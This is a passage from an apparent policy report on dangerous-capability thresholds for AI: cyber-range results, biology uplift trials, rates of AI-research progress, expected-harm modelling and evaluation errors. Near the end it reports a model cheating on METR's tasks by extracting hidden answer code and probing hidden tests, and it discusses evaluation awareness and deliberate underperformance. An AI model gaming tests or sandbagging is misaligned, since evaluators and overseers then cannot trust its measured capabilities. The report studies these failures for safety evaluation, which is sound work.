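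The number of runs affects how strict the floor is. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts on average has a 35% chance of failing every run if there are ten, and a 59% chance if there are five. A developer that wanted to stay below the floor would do as few runs as possible. Under the upper-bound rule for uplift trials, by contrast, a developer gains from collecting more evidence. Anterola and colleagues require evaluators to fix the number of runs in advance but do not say what it should be.

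To protect against a lucky run, the rule needs a cut-off above zero or a minimum number of successes. Suppose the lower bound on the success rate had to exceed 5%. With ten runs, two successes give a lower bound of 3.7% and three give 8.7%, so a model would need three. AISI first counted two successes for GPT-5.5 and later counted three, so an unexplained difference of one run would decide whether the model crossed the cut-off.

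McFadyen and colleagues use a simpler safeguard on other tests, counting a task as within a model's reach only after two independent successes. The next table shows, for each option, the chance that a model with a given true success rate would cross the line.

| True success rate | Any success in 10 | Two or more in 10 | Three or more in 10 (bound above 5%) | Six or more in 50 (bound above 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
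| 1% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.01% | Almost 0% |
| 5% | 40% | 9% | 1% | 4% |
| 20% | 89% | 62% | 32% | 95% |
| 60% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 99% | Almost 100% |

With ten runs, a rule strict enough to avoid false alarms from lucky successes misses about two thirds of the models that succeed a fifth of the time. Fifty runs nearly eliminate both errors, probably at modest cost. On a different AISI range, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run, which cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, fifty runs of 100 million tokens each would cost about $11,500.

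There is still a case for acting on any success, because an attacker who can keep retrying does not need a reliable model. At a true success rate of 5%, 20 tries give a 64% chance of at least one success if failed attempts have no consequences. That condition holds on AISI's range, where a model is not penalized for setting off alerts, but on a real network an early failure might warn the defenders. If regulators want a rule this cautious, they should state it as "any completion" and drop the interval.

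They should also have someone check how the model succeeded. A fault in the range could let a model finish when it would never succeed on a sound range, and that error would not show up in any confidence interval.

### Whether the range still separates models

The Last Ones stopped separating the leading models as a yes-or-no line in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both crossed it. The number of completions could still rank them for a time, since 6 of 10 leaves room for improvement. But AISI had already warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the most capable models, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for test environments with active defenders.

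AISI has since built harder ranges. The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes its hardest successor, Zero Energy, as having stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

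In December 2026, AISI reported that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with one further run lost to a technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, using a one-sided 95% confidence bound.

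Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems sooner than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI team was responding to the intrusion, so the results don't show that the models could defeat a well-staffed company. But a model that solves Zero Energy every time would very probably finish the easier range, The Last Ones, in most attempts, so that range is no longer much help in judging which leading model is more dangerous.

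The test could still serve as a floor, meant to catch any model above a minimum level, because smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights will keep releasing models near that level for some time. Zero Energy might suit one of the higher floors, but it would give little warning, since one model never succeeded and the next two always did.

### Why biology has no equivalent

Anterola and colleagues applied the same criteria to biological weapons and found no test that met all of them. They divide an attack into six stages. The main obstacle at stage 1 and in part of stage 3 is a lack of information, while stages 2, 4 and 5 depend more on physical work and practised skill. Most tests cover stages 1 and 3, because testers can measure a model's knowledge by asking it questions.

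The tests of knowledge are largely saturated. OpenAI has acknowledged this for a set of long written questions about biological threats, which it developed with Gryphon Scientific. The best models already score near the maximum on these questions, so a higher score would reveal little.

Tests of practical skill are less saturated but cover fewer stages. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems that arise in laboratory work, the best models score about 52% and human experts about 22%. Several companies use this test, but it applies mainly to stage 3. Expert-level performance can't serve as a trigger because models have already passed it.

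Only Anthropic's expert uplift trials come close to covering the whole path. In one series, which scored written protocols, participants with Claude Opus 4 did 1.82 times as well as the control group, and those with Claude Opus 4.5 did 1.97 times as well. Anthropic had set a ratio of 2 in advance as the level of concern. A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic reported these ratios without confidence intervals, so the rise toward 2 and the later drop may not reflect real differences between the models. Other companies can't repeat the trials, which follow no common standard.

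Evaluators can let a model attempt an entire cyberattack on a simulated network and count how often it succeeds, but nobody can do the same with a biological weapon. The trial by Hong and colleagues came closer to a full test than a written exam does, but it covered only part of the path to a weapon.

Anterola and colleagues can therefore only describe what a biological floor should look like. Specialists would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and evaluators would combine the estimates using the random sampling that Murray and colleagues propose. The model would cross the floor if its uplift in overall success exceeded a set ratio, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulated scenarios. With a ratio of 2, this most naturally means that success at least doubled in more than one scenario in ten. The help would also have to be concentrated at stages 2, 4 and 5, so that saturated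 scores at the informational stages alone could not trigger the floor.

The estimates for those three stages do not yet exist, and no current test measures stage 5 directly. The structure of the calculation is also uncertain, because an attacker may have several routes through a stage. If there are three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 27%. A model that treated the stage as a single 10% obstacle would underestimate the attacker's chance of success.

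### A line based on the rate of progress

For AI systems that automate AI research, Anterola and colleagues use a different kind of indicator. The concern is that faster progress in general would leave less time to prepare for every other danger and might make new models harder to understand and control. They measure the speed of progress itself because it doesn't lead to a particular harm by any single route.

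All three leading companies already have thresholds of this sort. OpenAI's Critical tier requires a new model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is two years' worth of progress in one year, plausibly because of automation. Google DeepMind refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

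Anterola and colleagues reconcile the first two by reading "several months" as three. Three months at five times the normal rate produce 15 months' progress, and a year at twice the normal rate produces 24. Both are 12 months more than usual. They propose a common line that a model would cross if it caused progress at least five times the normal rate for at least three months. They chose the faster rate because reaching it takes a more advanced model, so every company should be able to accept it as a minimum.

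The match holds only for those durations. A company that progressed at four times the trend for two years would make eight years' progress, six more than usual, without crossing the common line. It would have crossed Anthropic's line long before the two years ended, if automation was a plausible cause of the faster progress.

To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and so remains useful as long as some of them are unsaturated. The rate is the difference between the scores of two of a company's leading models, divided by the time between their releases:

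r = (C<sub>new</sub> − C<sub>old</sub>) ÷ (t<sub>new</sub> − t<sub>old</sub>).

Evaluators divide this by a baseline rate from a fixed past period. If the baseline moved forward each year, steady acceleration would keep raising it, and progress might never look unusual.

Anterola and colleagues test the line on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores they read from a chart in Anthropic's system card. Mythos Preview scored 161, up from Claude Opus 4.5's 145 about 134 days earlier, a gain of about 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, calculated from two earlier Claude models, is about 16.4 points a year. Progress was therefore 2.66 times the baseline rate, well short of the five times needed to cross the line, which would have required a score of about 175. Even so, Anthropic had gained roughly seven months' more progress than the trend predicted.

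The line can be crossed only after research has already sped up. Researchers made Mythos Preview with the help of earlier models, so its score reflects what those models contributed. Mythos Preview's own contribution will appear in the scores of its successors, at least three months later under the rule. By then the company may have been using the faster methods for some time, and a model that caused the acceleration would already have helped build the next one. The cyber floor avoids this delay because evaluators can run its test before a model is released.

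The cause of any acceleration may also be unclear, since a company could progress faster by buying more computing power. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether spending on computing jumped at the same time and whether models improved unusually quickly on tests of AI research. They add that faster progress might justify precautions whatever its cause.

A company could also delay the trigger by holding back a model's release. The calculation should ideally use the date a model became available inside the company, but outsiders often know only the release date. If a company's own researchers used a model for six months before its release, the measured rate would fall even though progress had not slowed. Anterola and colleagues say external audits may be needed to prevent this.

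## Estimating expected harm without reliable likelihoods

The thresholds for cyberattacks and AI research depend on test results and rates of progress, so a company can apply them without estimating how much damage a model would do. But without such an estimate, it can't tell whether the thresholds are set at the right level. A threshold set at a model's first completed attack on a simulated network may be much too strict or much too lenient, depending on how many criminals would use the model and what their attacks would cost.

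Although risk is harder to assess than capability, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies estimate the damage anyway, mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company that decides in advance how much risk it will accept will find it harder to rationalize the risk from its finished model later. A limit on risk also lets the company choose its safeguards, so it isn't tied to methods that may soon be out of date.

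Koessler and colleagues suggest ways for an unreliable estimate to inform a decision without settling it. If an estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to run more thorough tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. It could also keep a capability threshold that looks too lenient given the estimate, if it had good reason to distrust the estimate. A company could abuse this freedom by distrusting only the estimates it dislikes, but requiring written reasons each time would make this easier to spot.

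Companies and governments each have only part of the information needed for a good estimate. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on how many attackers there are, what they want and where society is vulnerable.

### The expected-harm model

For one type of attack, the expected harm per year is

H = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $5 million = $100 million. If an AI model becomes available and criminals now make 1,200 attempts, of which 3% succeed, it rises to 1,200 × 0.03 × $5 million = $180 million. The model has added $80 million a year.

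More attempts alone would have added $20 million, and a higher success rate alone would have added $50 million. The remaining $10 million comes from the two together, because the extra attempts also succeed more often. An uplift trial measures only the change in the success rate, so it would miss any harm from more people attacking or from the same people attacking more often.

P is itself the product of the probabilities at each stage, if the attacker has to pass every one. When a stage offers several independent routes and any one of them is enough, the chance of passing it is

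p = 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − p<sub>k</sub>).

With two routes that work 20% and 10% of the time, the attacker passes 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% of the time. A model that doubles the chance on the second route raises this to 36%, an increase of less than a third, because the attacker could often have used the first route instead. This calculation does not apply if the attacker can try only one route, which gives at most a 20% chance without the model. It also overestimates the chance if the routes tend to fail together, for instance because one good defence blocks both.

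### From test scores to probabilities

The arithmetic is simple, but someone has to supply the numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published by SaferAI in December 2025, sets out six steps for doing so:

1. Analysts choose a few representative scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The lists they use for cyber would give 560 combinations, so they keep those that are plausible, that resemble past attacks and in which AI is likely to help.
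2. They break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a success.
3. They estimate each of these for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI, relying on incident reports, historical rates and expert review.
4. They choose key risk indicators, which in practice are benchmarks.
5. Experts estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given benchmark result.
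6. A computer draws a value for every quantity from the experts' ranges and calculates the harm, then repeats this many times to show how widely the yearly harm could vary.

The SaferAI team ran a small test of the expert review in step 3. They gave a cybersecurity specialist 12 probabilities with the reasons for each, three of which they had falsified along with their reasons, and he objected to all three. The result is reassuring, but the test involved only one reviewer and could not reveal mistakes that most specialists share.

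Step 5 is the hardest, because no records link a benchmark score to a criminal's chance of success. The team uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a modified form of the Delphi method. Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value falls in that range. For example, an expert might give a range of 10% to 40%, a best guess of 20%, and 80% confidence in the range. The experts then discuss their reasons as a group and revise their numbers individually.

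To combine the revised estimates, the analysts run simulations that each take all their values from one randomly chosen expert. This does not require the experts to agree, and it preserves the differences between optimists and pessimists. Averaging across experts at each stage instead would usually make the attack look less likely to succeed, as it does when evaluators average across participants at each stage.

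To connect these estimates to test scores, the analysts rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, they ask the experts to estimate the chance of success if the attackers' model could reliably solve that task but nothing harder, where "reliably" means more than nine times out of ten. An expert might answer 10% with no useful AI, 18% for a medium task and 30% for a hard one. If the hardest task a model could reliably solve was halfway in difficulty between the medium and hard tasks, the estimate would be 24%.

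Once the experts have given their estimates, analysts can convert a new model's score into a risk estimate without consulting them again. The conversion assumes that a model able to solve a hard task can also solve every easier one, which isn't always true. Collecting the experts' estimates is also laborious. A scenario with ten quantities and five tasks requires 50 sets of estimates from each expert, and the whole process can take up to a month of part-time work.

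### Nine cyber scenarios

The same team tried the method in a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which modelled nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. The study used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

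Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as each of five imaginary specialists. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in October 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline. The largest increase was for amateurs sending fraudulent emails. A model able to solve all the benchmark tasks would add significantly more harm. The best models are now closer to that level. They solved 55% of Cybench when Murray and colleagues ran their simulations and now solve about 93%.

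No single quantity accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. Murray and colleagues compared the contributions using logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. In the earlier example, attempts rose by a factor of 1.2 and the success rate by a factor of 1.5. The logarithms of these factors are about 0.18 and 0.41, so attempts account for 31% of the increase and the success rate for 69%.

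In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected harm fell. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall comes from how the estimates were made. Suppose a successful attack without AI usually costs $1 million but has a 10% chance of costing $50 million, for an average of $5.9 million. If an estimator puts the cost with AI close to $2 million and leaves out the rare expensive attack, the typical cost doubles but the average falls by two thirds. Murray and colleagues found that the language model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average in this way.

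The small-business scenario allowed a direct comparison between the language model and human experts. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of the numbers of attackers and attempts and the amount of damage, which have no upper limit, were as much as 70% lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, halving all three would cut the expected harm to an eighth. In the full calculation, the increase in total harm based on the experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase based on the model's, so the results for the other eight scenarios may well be too low.

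The human estimates aren't a reliable standard either. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline they had been shown, and another expert gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty. Experts whose best guesses were far from the group's should have given wider ranges, but some barely widened theirs. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and say the results are more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities.

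### A small Bayesian network

In January 2026, Krystal Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley argued in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that developers should move from yes-or-no capability thresholds to probabilities, and proposed using Bayesian networks to do it. In such a network, each node represents something uncertain, and an arrow from one node to another means the first affects the probability of the second.

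For example, in a hypothetical network with three nodes, the first node represents whether a model's safeguards hold against a determined attacker. Arrows run from it to the other two nodes, success at stage 1 and success at stage 2, because an attacker who gets past the safeguards has the model's help with both stages.

| Safeguards | Probability | Success at stage 1 | Success at stage 2 | Success at both |
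|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 70% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Fail | 30% | 60% | 60% | 36% |

The chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 36%, or 13.6%. Each stage succeeds 32% of the time on average, so an analyst who multiplied the two averages would get about 10%. That is too low because both stages become easier when the safeguards fail.

A developer can also update the network with new evidence. If investigators learn that an attacker has passed stage 1, the probability that the safeguards have failed rises from 30% to 0.3 × 0.6 ÷ 0.32, or about 56%. The chance of success at stage 2 then rises from 32% to about 43%, even without direct evidence about stage 2. The developer can also use the network to estimate the effect of an improvement. Reducing the chance that the safeguards fail from 30% to 10% would cut the attack's chance of success from 13.6% to 7.2%. A developer with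 only a point estimate of 10% would have to start again in either case.

Murray and colleagues' cyber models are also Bayesian networks, with the benchmark score as a common cause. Larger networks soon need a great many probabilities. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight, one for each combination, and a node with ten needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of these for AI-enabled attacks, because there is little data on them.

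The Berkeley researchers concede that the available data may also be biased, since security companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate the threats they sell protection against. Analysts would have to keep revising the network's structure, as well as its numbers, as attackers changed their methods. They also couldn't check the result against past cases, because there is no record of models crossing an intolerable-risk threshold. The researchers suggest partial checks instead, such as whether the network gives high probabilities to incidents that later happen.

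### The total cost of cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues apply the expected-harm formula to cybercrime as a whole, starting from the estimate of $500 billion a year. That figure combines global spending on cybersecurity with worldwide extrapolations from a survey of British businesses and a survey of American individuals. It leaves out stolen intellectual property and reputational damage, which are harder to measure. The estimate's tenfold range, from $100 billion to $1 trillion, carries over into any figure for the harm AI adds.

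The AI part of the calculation is even less certain. Anterola and colleagues chose the number of attacks of each type, their chances of success and the effect of AI on both, and they describe all these values as their own illustrative priors. They assume that AI increases the number of attacks and, for some types, the success rate, but not the damage per successful attack.

They also multiply the harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access, lower for access limited to vetted users, and can be higher if the developer publishes the model's weights, because users can then remove its safeguards. A factor of 0.2 for vetted access would reduce $25 billion of added harm to $5 billion. Anterola and colleagues say the evidence for these factors is the weakest in the calculation. The ranking of the release methods is plausible, but nobody has measured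 the size of the differences.

These uncertainties compound. If AI increased the cost of cybercrime by 5%, the added harm would be $5 billion, $25 billion or $50 billion a year, depending on whether the starting total was the low, central or high figure. If the increase could be anything from 1% to 20%, the added harm could be anywhere from $1 billion to $200 billion a year. That range is too wide for a regulator to base a decision on any single figure within it.

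Even if AI makes cybercrime only slightly worse, the added cost is very large whichever total is used. From the lowest starting total of $100 billion, a 1% increase adds $1 billion a year. A cyber threshold can therefore be worth having even if a model's effect on crime is too small to notice in the yearly totals, which are uncertain by hundreds of billions of dollars. This calculation does not show that any particular model has caused such an increase.

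### Counting the defenders

These calculations include attackers who use AI but mostly leave out defenders who do. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their cyber models don't allow for new or better defences. They justify this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster.

That may be true for a while, but leaving out defensive use could make a decrease in expected harm look like an increase. In the earlier example, a model raised the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 3%. If defenders used the same model to find and repair their own flaws, and this brought the success rate down to 1.5%, expected harm would be $90 million, which is $10 million less than before the model existed. A calculation that counted only the attackers would have shown an increase of $80 million.

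Defensive benefits also depend on who has access and when. If a company gives its model to defenders some months before the public, they can repair flaws before most attackers can look for them. If it publishes the weights immediately, attackers and defenders get the model at the same time, and small organisations that are slow to install repairs may stay exposed for years. Analysts should therefore estimate the effect on defence separately for each kind of release.

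Benefits outside security, such as new medicines, belong in the decision about how much risk is acceptable, which is separate from the harm estimate. A reduction in successful attacks belongs in the harm estimate because it lowers the harm itself. If a company also cites that reduction as a reason for a more lenient limit, it counts the same benefit twice.

### Why the method stalls in biology

Researchers can fill in the same formula for biological weapons. The SaferAI methodology paper describes work by Luca Righetti of GovAI, who estimated how much AI would raise the likelihood of a lone attacker causing an epidemic if it enabled more science students to complete a difficult laboratory task. For Anterola and colleagues, who could only describe what a biological threshold should look like, the formula's main use in biology is to identify missing evidence.

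In cyber, events can prove an estimate wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly losses stay flat, the analysts know to review their assumptions. One of the team's scenarios predicts that ransomware gangs will carry out substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, an increase large enough for security companies to notice. Even such an increase would be imperfect evidence, because AI and crime are both changing quickly and one may not be causing the other.

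Biological attacks on a catastrophic scale are too rare for such a check. Suppose the yearly chance of one is 1 in 200 and AI doubles it to 1 in 100. The chance of seeing no attack over the next ten years falls only from about 95% to 90%, so ten years without an attack would be weak evidence that AI hasn't doubled the risk. The absence of past attacks sets an upper limit on the baseline risk, as the SaferAI team points out, but it can't show how much AI has added.

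There may also be fewer people to ask, since few specialists know both biology and AI well. Even for laboratory accidents, which involve no attacker, Gryphon Scientific's estimate covers a 23-fold range. A panel on biological weapons could follow the IDEA protocol perfectly and still produce numbers that nobody could test.

### How much expected harm is too much

Even a reliable estimate would need a limit to compare it with. The laws and rules that might supply one measure different things.

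| Rule | Harm | Limit on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | None stated |
| United States aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| British nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year |
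| British transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The aviation limit allows one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Senate Bill 53 puts numbers only on severity, so a company can't use it alone to decide whether a small chance of such an event is acceptable.

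The $1 billion threshold also applies to a single incident, while the expected-harm formula gives a yearly average. A model that causes 1,000 extra attacks a year at $5 million each adds $5 billion to the average, but each attack is far below the threshold. A model with a 1% yearly chance of causing a $2 billion attack adds only $20 million to the average, though that attack would be twice the threshold. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but still use the law as a benchmark. They also note that their cybercrime total includes spending on defence, whereas the law counts property damage. An estimate that AI adds billions of dollars a year in harm therefore can't show that a model poses a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

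To compare a model with the threshold in Senate Bill 53, analysts would have to estimate the yearly chance of at least one incident that large. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer such an estimate, but say their method is poorly suited to producing it. They asked experts for ranges around the average, and people find it hard to judge how often very rare, very damaging events will happen. If such events account for most of the harm, the method probably underestimates the average too.

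A regulator could add the missing likelihood, for instance by allowing each model no more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing an incident above the line. Together, twenty such models would have a chance of about 1 in 500, so the regulator would also have to decide how much risk the whole industry may create. Koessler and colleagues describe how American rocket-launch rules replaced separate limits with a combined one. The rules had allowed 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, and the new limit was 100 in a million for all three, close to the sum of the old limits. The period a limit covers also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months would miss an attacker who needed several years to build a weapon.

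Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mostly choose risk limits by copying other industries or countries. This works for the risk to any one person, where many regulators use a limit of one in a million a year. It is less helpful for disasters because countries' limits differ so much. The Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths are 100,000 times stricter than the British ones. Regulators can also look at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, or weigh costs against benefits. Maritime regulators weighed costs against benefits, using the aviation industry's revenue to estimate how much benefit justifies the risk of one death. Revenue would be a poor guide for AI, because a scientific advance can be worth far more to society than it earns for the company that made it possible.

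Many industries set two limits on risk rather than depend on one. Risk above the higher limit is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce. Between the two limits, a company has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This approach would suit AI because an error in the risk estimate would matter less. A model wrongly placed just below the higher limit would still need better safeguards, though its developer could argue about what counts as disproportionate.

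Koessler and colleagues would state any limit a regulator sets on added harm in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people.

### False precision

A number can make a guess look reliable, and this is more likely when the number comes from multiplying several guesses. An official who reads that a model adds $80 million a year in expected harm may not ask where the 3% success rate came from. Critics can reasonably say that a vague word like "substantial" is more honest, because nobody mistakes it for a measurement.

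Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Someone who thinks the success rate should be 2.5% can enter that figure and see expected harm fall from $180 million to $150 million. If the change doesn't affect the decision, they don't need to argue about it. Without numbers, two people who disagree about whether a model gives "substantial" help may never find out whether they differ about the number of attackers, their skill or the damage they would do.

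The reply is convincing as long as analysts publish their ranges and assumptions with their results and evidence eventually arrives to correct them. In cyber, such evidence does arrive to some extent. In biology, experts can locate a disagreement in the same way, but they may have no means of resolving it, and an early guess could last for years because nothing contradicts it.

A company also has an incentive to keep its estimate low, so it may not want to correct the numbers. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate different stages of an attack. An assessor who sees only one stage can't easily work out which answer would bring the total below the limit.

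## Known errors in capability evaluations

Even an impartial assessor relies on test results, which may be wrong. Some of the error is due to chance, and evaluators can reduce it by recruiting more people or running the test more often. The rest comes from how the test works, so repeating it makes evaluators more confident in the same wrong result. Some of these errors make a model look less capable than it is, while others exaggerate what people could do with it. Researchers have measured the size of only a few of these errors.

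### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability. A clumsy prompt, a missing tool, or a single attempt where a real user would make ten can lower the score. Refusals can lower it too. When Zhang and colleagues tested models alone on a long virology task, they scored each refusal as zero, although someone who got around the safeguards might have received a good answer. Elicitation errors almost always understate a model's ability, because poor elicitation can't create an ability the model lacks.

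AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), the largest recent measurement, estimates the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. For the leading models, the estimate is about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a person needs, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Those tasks matter most for a threshold, since a serious attack usually takes many steps.

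Testing with a small budget can also distort forecasts. Over the past year, AISI's estimates rose about 60% more steeply at the larger budget than at the smaller one. A developer that used small-budget tests to forecast when its models would cross a threshold would probably predict too late a date.

No single correction would work for every test. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones. On average, the larger budgets raised scores by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, which contains very hard mathematics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert-level questions from many subjects, but by only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The gains also differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

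McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit more than one answer raised scores by 6 to 17 points on all five benchmarks where they examined it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the software told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it did not. A real attacker targeting a computer often learns at once whether an attempt worked, whereas someone following a laboratory procedure may wait days for an unclear result. Weak elicitation therefore probably hides more ability in cyber than in biology. AISI also finds that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work.

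Better elicitation often costs only a little more. In one set of cyber tests, AISI found that the average run cost less than $1 on easier challenges and close to $100 on a few of the hardest. Even multiplied by many tasks and repeats, the total is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. More spending can't fully establish what a model can do, because no test can rule out a better prompt.

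### Improvement after the test

Evaluators test a model at one point in time, but users keep improving it afterwards. They can fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), build better software around it, or spend more on each task as prices fall. A model that stayed below a threshold in the laboratory could cross it a year later even if its developer changed nothing.

The problem is worst for open-weights models, which Raman and colleagues consider the easiest to fine-tune or to strengthen with further training in step-by-step reasoning. A company that hosts its own model can repeat its tests when better tools appear and restrict access if the results are worse. Once it publishes the weights, it can still repeat the tests but can no longer restrict access.

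Users can also combine models. Raman and colleagues warn that a model with detailed knowledge of weapons poses much more risk if it can work with a second model that plans well. Testing each model separately would miss this added risk. In preliminary work, AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, so someone with access to both can do more than the newest model's score suggests.

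Testing models one at a time can understate what a user could achieve with several. If two models each solve 60% of a set of tasks and their failures are unrelated, together they solve 1 − 0.4<sup>2</sup>, or 84%. But the user gets the full benefit only by recognising which answer is right. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler et al., 2026) calculates what several models and repeated attempts could achieve together, assuming a perfect choice among their answers, so the claim in its subtitle that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance describes a best case. A hacker who can try each answer on a target may come close to that best case, but a novice who can't tell good laboratory advice from bad will not.

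Nobody appears to have measured how much dangerous ability users typically add to a model after its release, and the release factor that Anterola and colleagues apply to open weights is only an assumption. A developer could get a rough estimate by fine-tuning its own model before release, as a determined user would, and testing it again. The estimate would still leave out methods invented later.

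### Full marks, cheating and faulty questions

A test that is too easy hides uplift as well as differences between models. If people without a model already average 80 points out of 100, no model can raise the average by more than 20, so a rule triggered by a 25-point gain will never apply. The evaluators need a harder test, because recruiting more people won't raise that limit.

Near the top of a test's range, the result can depend heavily on a few difficult tasks, so any fault in those tasks matters more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran into this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's "time horizon", meaning how many hours a skilled human would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. On one task,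 it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade its work.

METR obtained three very different estimates, depending on how it counted these attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
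| Not at all, by discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest for the same model on the same tasks, depending on how cheating is counted. Counting it as failure probably understates the model's ability, because the model may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success assumes that the model could have solved all of them. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a capable model, which is why the resulting interval is so wide.

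METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical tier for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the general trend in AI progress. That conclusion may well be right, but outsiders can't check all the evidence for it. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

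Cheating can itself be evidence of a dangerous ability. A model that breaks into the hidden part of a programming test has shown some skill at getting around restrictions, even though it hasn't shown that it can write the program. Evaluators concerned with cyberattacks should therefore report how a model cheated as well as how often.

Other errors can make a result too high or too low. In Zhang and colleagues' study, some participants found questions from two of the benchmarks online in full, which could have raised scores without any help from a model. The researchers stopped collecting data early on one benchmark and asked participants not to look up answers on the other. On a long virology task, they gave participants a published paper that described the central method. The researchers think this probably narrowed the gap between people with and without models, because everyone started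 with the most useful source.

### Evaluation awareness and the 60% proxy

Some models can distinguish a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. A model with this ability might deliberately underperform, so that evaluators miss something it would do for a user. It might also score too high by exploiting its knowledge that it is being tested.

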